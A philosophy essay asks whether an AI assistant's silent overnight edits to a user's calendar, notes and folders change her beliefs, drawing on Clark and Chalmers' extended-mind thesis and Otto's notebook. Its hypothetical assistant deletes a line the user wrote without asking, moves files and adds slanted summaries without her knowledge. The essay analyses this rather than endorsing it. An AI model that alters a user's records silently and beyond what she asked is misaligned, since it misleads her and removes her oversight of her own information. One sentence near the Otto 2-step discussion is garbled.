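# When an AI assistant edits a person's notes, calendar and files: does it change the world or the person?

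## What is the extended-mind thesis, and why does Otto's notebook matter here?

The extended-mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body can be part of a person's mental states, including beliefs. Its best-known defence is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which most people remember for the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes in a notebook what other people would remember. Clark and Chalmers argue that some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook. Many philosophers disagree and think the notebook is only a tool.

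In the original example, only Otto writes in the notebook. An AI assistant with access to someone's calendar, notes and folders can change all of them while that person sleeps. If Clark and Chalmers are right, some of those changes may be changes to what the person believes. Their critics would say the assistant has changed the person's belongings, perhaps harmfully, but not their mind. An external store is any record outside the body that a person uses to remember. A silent edit is a change that an assistant makes to a user's external store without the user's knowledge.

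### Believing something while asleep

Most of what people believe is not on their minds at any given moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought. Philosophers call his belief occurrent while the thought is at the front of his mind and dispositional (some writers say "standing") the rest of the time. Other dispositions work the same way. Even while lying in bed, Corina can be someone who runs a six-minute mile, because the claim is about what she would do under the right conditions.

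A popular answer to what makes a stored item in Harry's head a belief about ties, rather than a wish or an idle picture, is functionalism, the view that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. The encyclopedia uses the example of a hard drive, which can be made of plastic or steel and run on magnetic tape or lasers. It is a hard drive because of how it responds to a computer's prompts, and its materials matter only because they let it respond that way.

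Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, sort the causes and effects that matter for belief into inputs, outputs and an internal role. The input is typically evidence, as when someone sees rain and comes to believe that it is raining. The output is typically action that would get the person what they want if the belief were true. Internally, the person takes the belief as given while working out what to do.

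Functionalists can disagree about how much of this is essential. Some count both a belief's causes and its effects, while others, the dispositionalists, think that only the effects make a state a belief. The difference matters when someone other than the believer has put the information there.

### Tetris and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with a smaller claim, about cognitive processes, the operations a person uses to solve a problem. Imagine someone who has to judge whether shapes on a screen would fit into certain sockets. She could turn each shape in her imagination, press a button that turns it on the screen, or, in some science-fiction future, use a brain implant that turns it as fast as the computer does. Turning the shape in imagination is plainly cognition, and turning it with the implant seems to be cognition too. But the button performs the same sort of computation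 as the implant. The only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and an opponent can't simply appeal to that, because whether the skull matters is the question in dispute.

In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark adds a Martian born with the implant's machinery. He thinks nobody would hesitate to call the Martian's rotations mental.

The button exists in the computer game Tetris, in which players steer falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers cite figures from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including about 200 to select the button, while doing it in the head takes about 1000. More importantly, Kirsh and Maglio had evidence that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, and not just to position one they already know will fit. They call this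 an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to make some thinking easier. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam is not an epistemic action, because the physical change is the whole point.

From cases like this, Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule that a process that would count as cognitive if it happened in the head also counts as cognitive when it happens outside it. Philosophers now call this the parity principle. The name does not appear in the 1998 article, but Clark uses it in *Memento's Revenge*, where he describes the principle as a rule of thumb. To apply it, we imagine the same process going on inside a head and check whether anyone would then hesitate to call it cognitive. A button press does not have to resemble anything that neurons do to pass this test.

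An obvious worry is that a player can walk away from the console but not from their own brain. Clark and Chalmers see some merit in this, and agree that the abilities a person can bring to any task, wherever they are, are worth studying in their own right. But they take the worry to support a requirement of reliable coupling, meaning that the outside resource should generally be available when the person needs it. Even brains occasionally fall short of this, during sleep or drunkenness. A pocket calculator or a Filofax (a ring-bound paper organizer) would meet the requirement if the person always carried it.

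### From processes to beliefs

Clark and Chalmers acknowledge that everything in their article up to this point is compatible with the view that brain states settle all of a person's experiences, beliefs and desires, even if some of the processing happens outside the brain. They then argue for a stronger claim, that features of the environment can partly constitute a belief.

The first claim does not entail the second, though the two are easy to confuse and Clark himself moves between them. Carter and Kallestrup (2018) make this point in *Extended circularity*, and add that philosophers who accept extended cognition often reject the second claim. Part of the reason is that most philosophers think of a belief as a state a person is in, and showing that a process runs through a notebook does not yet show that any state of the person is located there. Farkas (2012), in *Two versions of the extended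 mind thesis*, finds the version about standing states much more interesting, because it brings out a tension in how people conceive of minds and selves.

When an assistant rewrites a note while its owner is asleep, it doesn't interrupt any process of thought. If the edit changes anything about her mind at that moment, it changes a stored belief. Silent edits therefore require the stronger claim, that beliefs can be extended as well as thought processes. The rest of this discussion is about extended beliefs, meaning dispositional beliefs whose content sits outside the body, and mostly sets the Tetris example aside.

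### Inga, Otto and Twin Otto

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Everyone agrees that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.

Otto has Alzheimer's, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns, and looks things up when he needs them. When he hears about the same exhibition, he finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. The entry is available when he needs it and guides what he does, just as Inga's memory does for her. If playing that role is what makes something a belief, then the entry is one of Otto's beliefs.

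Clark reports that the most common response to the example is still that Otto first believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about 53rd Street after he looked. He calls this the "Otto 2-step" and answers that one could say the same of Inga, who believed that her memory held the address, consulted it, and came up with 53rd Street. Nobody explains Inga's walk that way, because she normally has no beliefs about her memory and just uses it. The example supposes that Otto uses his notebook in the same way. The article describes mentioning the notebook in every explanation of what he does as taking "one step too many".

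This reply seems good to me-free eyes only for someone who really is like Otto.

The argument works only if the person uses the notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory. Someone who thinks "I'd better check my notes" fits the two-step story fairly well.

Clark and Chalmers go through the other differences between Otto and Inga and call them shallow:

- Someone could take Otto's notebook away. But a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and the mere possibility does not cost her the belief.
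- Otto's link to his notebook is slow. So is the link between memory and the rest of the mind in their invented character Lucy, who has unusual biology and who still clearly believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.
- Otto has to look at a page. But the Terminator, in the film, sees his memories displayed across his visual field, and they are memories all the same.

Clark and Chalmers argue that the word "belief" ought to cover Otto's case, because the wider notion is more unified and explains more. They decline to argue about whether standard English already uses the word that way. They suggest that the most consistent way to reject their view is to say that only occurrent beliefs, those currently in mind, are real, which would rule out Inga's belief as well as Otto's. They call that extreme, though Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts much of their argument and draws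 nearly that conclusion.

The case that matters most for silent edits is Twin Otto, who is exactly like Otto except that some time ago he mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. The two men are now physically identical from the skin inwards, but Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto walks to 51st. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the two men have different beliefs, and that the difference lies entirely in the notebooks.

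Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that what a person's thoughts are about can depend on surroundings and history, for example on which chemical substance the person has been calling "water". But Putnam's twins behave identically, because the difference between them lies far back in a causal chain. The two Ottos end up on different streets because their notebooks differ. Clark and Chalmers call their view active externalism because the outside item is driving behaviour now.

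Chalmers later tightened the claim in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, where he concedes that the 1998 article never states a single official thesis and that the obvious reading is too easy to accept. Suppose that a woman called Diva loses a little brain tissue and an external silicon circuit, wired to the rest of her brain, takes over its work. Even prominent opponents of the thesis agree that her thinking now extends outside her head. They dispute extension through perception and action, as when Otto reads his notebook and writes in it, so Chalmers includes perception and action in the definition. This revised thesis is bolder, and it is the one that applies to people who read their calendars off a screen. Chalmers remains sympathetic to it but has doubts. A footnote to the original article says that he and Clark are listed in order of their degree of belief in the central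 thesis, and Clark is listed first.

### Four conditions

If Otto's notebook can hold beliefs, it would be awkward if every library book could too. Near the end of the article, Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's case that make it natural to speak of belief there. The short names for these features are not theirs.

1. Constancy: where the information would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook.
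2. Availability: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: on retrieving it, he accepts it without checking.
4. Prior endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook's constancy, its availability and Otto's automatic endorsement of what it says "certainly play a crucial role". They are unsure whether he must also have consciously endorsed the information in the past, since people may be able to acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. In a footnote, they worry that requiring prior endorsement would make history part of what a belief is. One could drop the history and keep only conditions about how the person is now disposed to act, or allow some history as long as present features matter most. The article leaves both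 options open. When Clark restates the conditions in *Memento's Revenge*, he lists three and omits prior endorsement.

The doubt about prior endorsement comes from the disagreement among functionalists. Availability and automatic endorsement concern what an entry does when Otto needs it, while prior endorsement concerns how the entry got into the notebook. Someone who thinks that only effects make a state a belief has little reason to require it. But the requirement helps keep the mind to a plausible size, and Chalmers still mentions it as one way to avoid saying that people believe everything on Google.

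As a case loses these features, Clark and Chalmers say, the notion of belief applies less clearly, and in between there may be no fact of the matter. They expect the internet to fail on several counts for most people, but think "certain files on my computer" may qualify. They also allow that another person, such as a secretary, an accountant or a waiter who knows one's favourite meals, could hold some of one's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. The preprint of *The Extended Mind* gives a real example from a newspaper report. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one, recognized people for him.

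### Two remarks, and Ana's calendar

What follows builds on two short remarks from the last pages of the article. One is a question in a list of puzzle cases: "If Otto's notebook has been tampered with, does he believe the newly-installed information?" Clark and Chalmers answer none of the questions on the list, and say they do not think all of them have categorical answers. This one is hard because a forged entry can have constancy, availability and automatic endorsement as long as Otto suspects nothing, but it lacks prior endorsement, the one condition they were unsure about.

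The other remark is about ethics. Clark and Chalmers think that an extended mind implies an extended self, since a person's dispositional beliefs are part of who that person is, and some of Otto's are in the notebook. They add that in some cases interfering with someone's environment may have "the same moral significance as interfering with their person", but they do not say which cases. The suggestion does not depend on bad intentions, so it could in principle apply to a helpful edit as well as to a forgery.

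Now take Ana, who runs her working life out of a calendar, a collection of notes and a set of project folders. She has an AI assistant that can write to all of them. One night, while she is asleep, it makes three silent edits:

- (a) It moves Thursday's meeting from 3 pm to 4 pm, because the organizer did.
- (b) It merges two notes on a contractor and drops the line "overcharged us in March".
- (c) It moves an old project folder to an archive.

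The edits have different effects. The new meeting time is correct, and the old one would have made Ana an hour early. The merged note may contain nothing false, but a line that used to be in her notes is gone. The text in the project folder is unchanged, but she would now have to look for it in a different place.

When Ana wakes up, she has not yet seen or heard anything the assistant changed, so the changes have had no effect inside her skin. On the ordinary view, only her records are different, and she will find out, or fail to, when she next looks. But Clark and Chalmers said that Otto and Twin Otto believed different things even though they were alike from the skin inwards. This raises the question of whether Ana already believes or remembers something different from what she did when she went to bed and, if so, whether the assistant did something to her files or to her.

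## Do a user's notes, calendar and files still meet the conditions once an assistant can write to them?

Probably only some of Ana's files held beliefs of hers before the assistant edited them. She may rely on her calendar almost as Otto relies on his notebook, but barely remember what is in a folder from six years ago. So it makes sense to apply the four conditions (constancy, availability, automatic endorsement and prior endorsement) to each store separately, and sometimes to each entry.

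Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply the conditions. Kenneth Aizawa's blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* treats them as necessary and sufficient for information to be part of someone's mind. In the comments, Chalmers replies that he and Clark were only pointing to what makes Otto a clear case, and that looking for necessary and sufficient conditions is "usually pretty hopeless". He allows that failing too many of the conditions may be a sign that something isn't a belief.

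### Ana's four stores

Clark and Chalmers argue that a Filofax works much like Otto's notebook if its owner rarely acts on a relevant matter without looking in it. They think its entries count less clearly as beliefs if the owner is often content to say "I don't know" when the answer is on the page.

Ana's calendar largely meets these conditions. She checks it before telling a client whether she is free on Thursday, and if it shows a meeting at 3 pm, she turns up at 3 pm. She added most of the entries herself, by typing them or accepting invitations. Her access to it is good but not perfect. Heersmink (2014) points out in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* that a digital diary is useless with a flat battery and can break in more ways than a paper one, although an online calendar survives the loss of the phone.

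Her notes meet the conditions less consistently. She wrote them, so she tends to believe them, and she always opens the one on the contractor before hiring him. But she has forgotten that hundreds of the others exist, so they may never affect what she does, even if they are accurate, easy to find and in her own words.

The archive of old projects meets the conditions least well. Clark and Chalmers say of Lucy, whose memory has a slow link to the rest of her mind, that they would hesitate to credit her with a belief if she had to struggle to retrieve it and often failed. A brief struggle may not matter much, since, as Aizawa notes, someone who has the word "koala" on the tip of her tongue still seems to know what the animal is called. But digging through a decade of folders is normally a struggle much like Lucy's.

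In one way, the archive may meet the conditions better than it seems to. Heersmink describes people who store information in where they put physical objects, such as car keys that always go in the same spot or an article left on top of the pile because it needs reading. A folder can work the same way. If Ana keeps unfinished projects in one place and finished ones in another, she can tell from a folder's location whether she still owes someone work. An assistant that moves the folder changes that information, even if it leaves every file inside untouched.

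The shared document differs from Ana's other records because people besides her could always write to it. That doesn't disqualify it from being part of her mind. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink discuss a system that supplies facts about works of art from DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia. They suppose that one public database could be part of several people's minds at once. But Ana knows that her colleagues revise the document, so she reads it a little warily.

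For someone who works as Ana does, the results look roughly like this. The middle columns describe each store before the assistant arrives.

| Store | Constancy | Availability | Automatic endorsement | Prior endorsement | Once the assistant can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | High | High | High | High for entries she typed or accepted | New times may appear that she has never seen |
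| Notes app | High for a few notes, low for most | High if she remembers the note exists | High | High | Her own lines may vanish or sit beside lines she didn't write |
| File archive | Low | Low, unless she knows where the folder is | High once she opens a file | Mixed, since other people wrote many of the files | Folders may move, but the assistant may also find them faster |
| Shared document | Varies by project | High | Moderate | Only for parts she wrote or approved | Fairly little, since she already expects edits |

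The entry about finding folders faster deserves some weight because an assistant with access to Ana's archive could make more of it count as part of her mind. Clowes and colleagues describe AI tools that predict what a person will need and fetch it before she asks. If Ana's assistant did this reliably with her old projects, files that had been too hard to find might start to meet the availability condition, and in time the constancy condition as well. The assistant's edits to those files would then matter more.

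### Degrees of integration

Heersmink gives up on dividing tools into those that are part of the mind and those that are not. He describes eight dimensions along which a person and a tool can be more or less integrated:

- how information flows between them
- how reliable the access is
- how long the relationship lasts
- how far the person trusts the information
- how little attention it takes to use the tool
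- how easily the person understands its contents
- how closely the tool fits that person
- how much the person and the tool have changed each other

Otto and his notebook score high on nearly all of these dimensions, while a compass that someone borrows once scores low. Many cases fall in between, and it may not be clear what to say about them. He declines to rank the dimensions, although he reports that Robert Clowes considers trust and effortless use central for external memory.

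Write access first affects the flow of information. A person puts information into a shopping list or diary, and it stays as she left it until she takes it out. With a newspaper or train timetable, somebody else decides what it contains and the reader only takes information out. After the assistant's overnight edit, Ana gets the time of Thursday's meeting much as she would get a train time from a timetable, but the entry sits among ones she made herself and looks exactly like them.

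An assistant's ability to write to these records also affects trust, though less obviously. Heersmink says people trust their own records partly because they accepted the information when they wrote it down, and partly because they assume the records are private and nobody has tampered with them. He mentions an Australian television commercial in which a parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home edits the same list on a computer, adding things he wants. On a paper list, the parent might have noticed the child's handwriting.

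The trick in the commercial works because the parent still trusts the list. Write access removes one of the user's reasons for automatically endorsing what she reads, but it doesn't by itself weaken that endorsement. She carries on as before until she finds out about a change.

### Can Ana endorse an entry she has never seen?

Calendar entries written by an assistant are most likely to fail the condition of prior endorsement. Ana has never considered whether Thursday's meeting is at 4 pm, so she can't have consciously accepted that it is. But she did tell the assistant to keep her calendar up to date, and that may be enough to count as endorsement.

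An example from Clowes and colleagues supports this. Someone relies on a display that supplies facts about women's basketball, and the manufacturer discovers a bug that makes some of the facts wrong. The user would expect the manufacturer to fix it and would hardly object to getting the right answers. Clowes and colleagues use the example to argue against a blanket ban on changing what people believe, but it also suggests that a person can accept a source in advance, including its later corrections. Ana might likewise have accepted a rule that her calendar should show whatever time the organizer sets. The assistant applied her rule, and if it had woken her to ask, she would have agreed to the change and been annoyed at being woken.

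On the other side, the condition requires that the person accepted the information, and Ana only gave permission for a kind of action. Similarly, a patient who consents to brain surgery has not thereby accepted whatever she believes when she wakes up. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) makes a related point about trust, explaining that when an AI agent modifies a file, the user has to judge both whether it should have acted and whether the result is correct. Ana might authorize an edit that gets the time wrong, or agree with every word of an edit she never authorized.

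A silent edit also doesn't amount to a person letting an AI system make up her mind for her. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) sets out three conditions for that. The first, which it calls uptake, is that the system offers a suggestion that helps to constitute the person's new belief. When the assistant makes its edit overnight, it suggests nothing to Ana, and she isn't there to accept a suggestion.

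Another problem is that if permission for a source counted as endorsement of everything it will ever supply, a newspaper subscriber would already have endorsed tomorrow's edition. She still wouldn't count as believing tomorrow's news, because it wouldn't meet the other conditions. But the prior endorsement condition would no longer exclude anything, and part of its appeal was that it avoided counting people as believing everything on Google.

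Delegation seems most convincing when the permission determines what the entry should contain, as "Follow the organizer" determines the time of the meeting. "Tidy up my notes" doesn't determine whether the contractor overcharged anyone in March, so it can't count as Ana's acceptance of a note that leaves this out. Worse, prior endorsement may fail to flag the merged note, because the condition applies to what is in the store. The line about overcharging is no longer there, and every line that remains could be one that Ana wrote and accepted.

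It is unclear how much a failure of prior endorsement matters. Clark and Chalmers say that Twin Otto "mistakenly wrote" 51st Street in his notebook, but not what kind of mistake it was. If someone had given him the wrong address, he accepted it and wrote it down. But if his pen slipped, he had accepted 53rd Street and never 51st, and they would still credit him with believing that the museum is on 51st. Anyone who disqualifies Ana's 4 pm entry because she never saw it has to defend a condition that Clark and Chalmers were unsure about and that Clark later left out.

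### When Ana starts checking

Suppose Ana now learns that the assistant has been editing her files, and she starts checking her calendar against her email before she leaves for meetings. She endorses the calendar entries less automatically than before, so on the original account they are less clearly beliefs, and her mind may now include less than it did before she found out.

There is some evidence that people become harder to fool in this way. Pereira (2021), in *Susceptibility to External Memory Store Manipulation*, ran three pre-registered experiments in which participants saved information in an external store and the experimenters then secretly changed it. Participants could become less likely to fall for the change if the experimenters told them about an earlier manipulation of the same store and warned them that they would later lose access to it. The experiments tested an explicit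 warning about one store, and they don't show how long people would stay suspicious of a calendar they use every day.

Suspicion may also change what people keep in their heads. *Let it go*, a study of reminders, reviews experiments in which participants wrote down words as they studied them. The experimenters then took the list away. Participants who had expected to keep it remembered less than those who had known they would lose it. A common interpretation is that people let a reliable store replace their own memory, but also memorize the information when they expect to lose access. If Ana responded to an unreliable calendar in the same way, she would remember her appointments and use the calendar as a backup. Her beliefs about Thursday would then be ordinary ones, held in her own memory like Inga's.

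This only helps with new entries. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* describes experiments in which participants saved lists of 48 words to a computer. Those who expected to have the list during the test recalled fewer words without it, and in a recognition test they more often accepted words that had not been on it. Someone who has trusted her notes for years may remember very little that she could check them against. Ana can doubt her note about the contractor and have no idea what used to be in it.

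All of this assumes that trust bears on what is in a person's mind, which Aizawa denies. He describes Dotto, an otherwise normal man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, even though they are always right. If memory required automatic endorsement, these names would not be memories, a conclusion Aizawa considers absurd. In a later version, Dotto trusts his memory for faces until a science article wrongly persuades him not to. The information in his head hasn't changed, and it would be strange if the article had deleted his memories by making him doubt them.

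Ana is in the same position as Dotto after the article. If Aizawa is right that trust is irrelevant, and if internal and external memories deserve the same treatment, then her discovery doesn't remove anything from her mind. Aizawa wouldn't put it this way, because he doesn't think minds extend into notebooks. But a defender of the extended mind thesis could accept his point about Dotto and conclude that a person's notes can remain part of her mind even after she becomes suspicious of them.

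Daniel Weiskopf's reply in the same comments seems better. He suggests that Dotto does remember the name but doesn't believe that it is the person's name. Information counts as a memory if it is an accessible trace of the right sort, but the person must also accept it for it to be a belief. Chalmers adds that by "endorse" he and Clark meant, more or less, "occurrently believe". Aizawa objects that this makes the condition trivial. It does become less informative, since Otto would then have a standing belief partly because he'd form a conscious one whenever he looked, but it still separates Dotto from other people. If Weiskopf is right, Ana's calendar could remain part of her memory after she stops believing what it says.

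Some checking differs from Dotto's. In the think-aloud study *Mediated autobiographical remembering in the digital age*, some participants who remembered a particular day in detail still consulted an external record to confirm it. They presumably already had a belief about the day before they looked. Similarly, Ana can check her email before an important meeting and still believe her calendar. But if she won't act on any entry until she has confirmed it elsewhere, she probably no longer believes it.

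### Should anyone endorse automatically?

Perhaps people who use AI well never meet the conditions. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that automatic endorsement is the main way human-AI teams fail. Their evidence includes a study of mammograms in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. They conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". They would keep the original conditions for things like notebooks and recognize another kind of extension for AI, in which the person trusts the system only as far as its record justifies.

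But they also cite radiologists who gave correct AI predictions too little weight, and they describe the two errors as symmetrical, so it's hard to see why uncritical acceptance should be the main one. The radiologists who were given wrong suggestions at least knew they were looking at suggestions. When Ana opens her calendar, the assistant's entries don't look like AI output, so a rule like "be critical of AI output" doesn't help her with them.

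The argument also draws a conclusion about what is part of people's minds from a claim about how they should use these systems. The automatic endorsement condition concerns what a person does when she retrieves information, whether or not it is wise. If Otto automatically believed everything in a badly kept notebook, he would still meet it. In practice, people become less careful when a system seems good. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters with a better AI tool read résumés less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. After a few months without an obvious mistake, Ana may well go back to trusting her calendar, and she will then meet the condition again.

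Trust and care can also coexist if they come at different times. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Clark himself recommends "extended cognitive hygiene" for people who use generative AI, meaning critical habits about what they let into their thinking. Ana could examine an entry once, when it goes into the calendar, and then rely on it without further thought, which is roughly how Otto uses his notebook. If the assistant edits the calendar silently, she misses the one moment when she would have examined the entry.

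### Is the assistant part of Ana's mind too?

Ana relies on the assistant as well as on the files, so someone could argue that both are part of her mind. If the assistant is, its edits are her own revisions, and nobody has done anything to her. Otherwise, the edits come from outside her mind.

*AI as IA* (2025) considers a version of the first option, in which a man called Theodore leaves his ethical reasoning to an AI advisor. If the device has become an extension of his mind, one might say that he is still authentically doing the reasoning. Clowes and colleagues show a less comfortable consequence through the example of Janet, a recruitment consultant whose AI tool turns out to discriminate between candidates. The developer seems to be to blame if the tool is separate from Janet, but if it is part of her cognitive system, the biased decisions look like hers. By the same reasoning, if the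 assistant is part of Ana's cognitive system, she deleted the line about the contractor while she was asleep.

Heersmink, following John Sutton, notes that memories in the brain blend, interfere with one another and change as new information arrives, while written records normally stay the same. An assistant that merges related notes overnight makes Ana's notes behave a little more like her biological memory, which also changes without her supervision.

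But the test for the assistant is different from the test for her notes. A note can hold one of her beliefs if it is available, she regularly consults it and she accepts its contents. She doesn't consult or accept the assistant's decision to drop a line, because she reads the merged note without knowing that the assistant made one. The edit would count as her own revision only if the assistant's editing were one of her thought processes, and her trust in the finished note doesn't show that it is.

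None of the four conditions restricts who else can change a store of information. A surgeon who tampered with Inga's brain could alter her mind without becoming part of it. The same is true of people who remember things for someone else. Nell Wooden may have held some of her husband's beliefs about who was who in a hotel lobby, but a decision by her to give him a wrong name would not have been a change of mind on his part.

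So an edit can come from outside Ana's mind and still change something inside it. The assistant can also make a revision that is hers, even though it is outside her mind. When she says "move Thursday to four" and the assistant does it, she has revised her own calendar, just as Otto would if he asked a friend to write in his notebook. But the assistant deleted the line she wrote about being overcharged from the contractor's note without asking her.

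## If an assistant silently changes an entry, what happens to the user's beliefs and memory?

Suppose that Clark and Chalmers are right, and that some of Ana's notes and calendar entries hold some of her beliefs. (The case against them comes later.) It still isn't obvious what happens to those beliefs when the assistant edits the entries overnight. Clowes and colleagues imagine an intruder who changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook from 53rd Street to 43rd Street while he is asleep. They think the intruder seems to have changed Otto's belief about where the museum is before he wakes up.

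This answer requires dropping the condition of prior endorsement, because Otto has never accepted the new address. Someone who keeps that condition will say that Otto has lost his belief about 53rd Street and has no new one until he reads the forged entry and accepts it. The conditions can be read dispositionally, so that only an entry's present role matters, or historically, so that how the entry got there matters too.

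### Going by what an entry does now

On the dispositional reading, an entry holds one of Ana's beliefs if she would consult it when it mattered, could find it easily and would accept what she found. Suppose that while she sleeps, the assistant changes Thursday's meeting in her calendar from 3 pm to 4 pm. If a friend had woken her just before the edit and asked when the meeting was, she would have checked her phone and said three. Just after the edit, she would have said four. Nothing relevant in her brain changed, but her dispositions about Thursday did, and on this reading that is enough to change a standing belief.

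The best argument for the dispositional reading is an analogy with memories in the brain. Suppose a surgeon replaces Inga's memory of 53rd Street with one of 51st, and Inga hasn't thought about the museum since. It is natural to say that she now thinks the museum is on 51st Street, and strange to say that she won't think so until she next thinks about the museum. The same goes for someone who picks up a street name from an image that flashed by too quickly to notice. If a planted memory can be a belief before its owner has considered it, parity is a reason to think that a planted notebook entry can be one too.

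Ordinary memory also raises a problem for requiring prior endorsement. In *Is external memory memory?*, Michaelian (2012) considers a list of proposed criteria for external memory that includes past endorsement. He argues from research on forgetting, and on how people monitor their own memories, that biological memory fails most of these criteria. It might fail past endorsement because people can remember things they never consciously accepted as true. For example, many people know which of their neighbours has a red door, but few ever consciously endorsed that belief.

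Clark also seems to think that a forged notebook is still part of Otto's cognitive system while Otto suspects nothing. He says that if someone interfered with the notebook, it would stop being part of that system once Otto noticed and became cautious.

The dispositional reading has an odd consequence. If a fault made the assistant move the meeting between 3 pm and 4 pm every minute from 1 am to 6 am, Ana would change her mind 300 times while she slept. A defender could reply that a belief has to last a little longer than a minute, and that there is no fact about what Ana believes while the fault continues. But we would have to say something similar about a brain in which the stored time kept changing, so the problem isn't specific to calendars.

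### Going by how it got there

Clark and Chalmers leave open whether a person believes what is on the page in front of her before she reads it. Most people would say she doesn't, and Ana hasn't read the 4 pm entry either. The historical reading treats the two cases alike. On the dispositional reading, the difference has to come from constancy, since Ana hardly ever acts on a Thursday appointment without opening her calendar, while the person with the unread page doesn't regularly rely on it.

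The prior endorsement condition is somewhat too strict. When Ana sees "4 pm" at breakfast and accepts it, she still doesn't fully meet the condition, since the entry is there because of the assistant's edit, not her acceptance. Taken literally, the condition means that 4 pm could never become an extended belief of hers, however often she read it, unless she deleted the entry and typed it in again. A better version would depend on why the entry is still there, and it is still there because she has seen it and left it alone.

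A defender of the historical reading must also account for Inga after her surgery. They could deny that she believes anything about 51st Street until she next thinks of the museum, but that would also rule out the beliefs about red doors. Or they could require endorsement only for information outside the head, but that breaks with parity unless notebooks and brains differ in some relevant way.

Kim Sterelny argues, in work that Clark discusses, that diaries and notebooks sit in a shared space where other people can deceive and sabotage, while the parts of a brain have evolved to cooperate. Perhaps, then, a notebook entry should count as a person's belief only if she put it there. Clark replies that brains are vulnerable too, since a good psychologist can produce false memories. He thinks what matters is the level of vulnerability that is normal for the person's situation, and that how carefully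 she guards against tampering is a good guide to that level.

That reply is weaker for Ana than for Otto. Otto can ignore forgers because there aren't any, but something other than Ana writes to her calendar every night. Her lack of caution may only show that she hasn't adjusted to the change. Still, this suggests that she should be more careful. It doesn't show that she lacks the belief, because people who trust a bad source believe what they get from it.

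The dispositional reading therefore seems the better account of belief. Ana loses the same belief on either reading, though, so the choice between them matters less than it might seem. If she kept "3 pm" only in the calendar, she loses that belief as soon as the entry changes, whether or not she now believes "4 pm".

### Ana's three edits

Clowes and colleagues borrow a distinction from Carter's *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation* (2020) between manipulation that gives a person new beliefs and manipulation that erases beliefs she already has. Moving the meeting does both. While Ana slept, the organizer made her belief about Thursday false by changing the time, and the assistant made her right again by changing the entry. On the dispositional reading, she now has a true belief that she did nothing to form. On the historical reading, she has no belief stored in her calendar about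 the meeting time until breakfast, unless her standing instruction to follow the organizer counts as endorsement in advance.

On either reading, deleting "overcharged us in March" erases a belief, provided that the line functioned as one. Ana always opens the note before she hires the contractor. Yesterday she would have seen the line and haggled or called someone else, whereas today she would just hire him.

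Losing a line from a note is partly like forgetting it. If the notes app keeps old versions, Ana can still recover the line, much as a person could recover a memory with the right cue and some effort. But someone who forgets a quarrel over a bill may still feel a vague dislike of the man, or a sense that she meant to bring something up, whereas the merged note leaves no such trace. It also looks like a complete record of Ana's dealings with him, so when she reads it and finds no complaint, she may conclude that there was never anything to complain about. She would then have inferred a new false belief from a note in which every sentence is true.

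Archiving the project folder makes its contents less available without changing the text. Clowes and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a software update keeps all of an app's functions but changes how to reach some of them. A user who had taken weeks to master the app temporarily gets worse at her task. If Ana finds the folder with a quick search, the change has hardly affected her. If she looks in the old place and gives up, the contents of the files no longer guide what she does, and on the dispositional reading she has lost those beliefs even though the files still contain them.

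If she had left the folder among her current projects because she still owed the client a report, she may also lose the belief that she owes it, which the folder's position stored, and wrongly conclude that the work is finished.

### Summaries, tags, sort order and reminders

An assistant often changes a person's notes without editing her sentences. Suppose it adds a two-line summary to the top of Ana's long note about a client. Ana had written that he liked the proposal but couldn't agree to the price until his board met in June. The summary describes him as "hesitant about price". Her own sentences are still there, but if she would now stop reading after the second line, the summary has replaced them as what she relies on. She is disposed to offer him a discount when he only needs time. On the historical reading, she doesn't believe the summary until she has read it, but either way she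 no longer relies on the sentences below it.

A tag like "2025" on an invoice only makes it easier to find, but "difficult client" is a claim about someone, and Ana may later mistake it for her own.

Sort order affects which entries Ana sees. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes a similar effect in Apple Photos, which picks family Christmas pictures from different years and sets them to sentimental music. The software may leave out pictures in which people look tense. Every photograph is genuine, but together they show the viewer a warmer family history than the one she lived through. Osler calls this "narrative railroading" and thinks it affects how people remember as well as what they remember. A notes app that always puts cheerful project updates above complaints could similarly give Ana a rosier view of her year.

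An assistant can turn an old note into a belief without editing it, by reminding the user of it. Ana's forgotten notes fail the constancy condition, but if the assistant reliably shows her one at the right moment, that note starts to guide her like any other belief. The historical reading doesn't exclude the note, because she did write it and accept it. But she may have changed her mind since. A line from six years ago that reads "don't work with Lee again" could start guiding her again even though she and Lee made up long ago.

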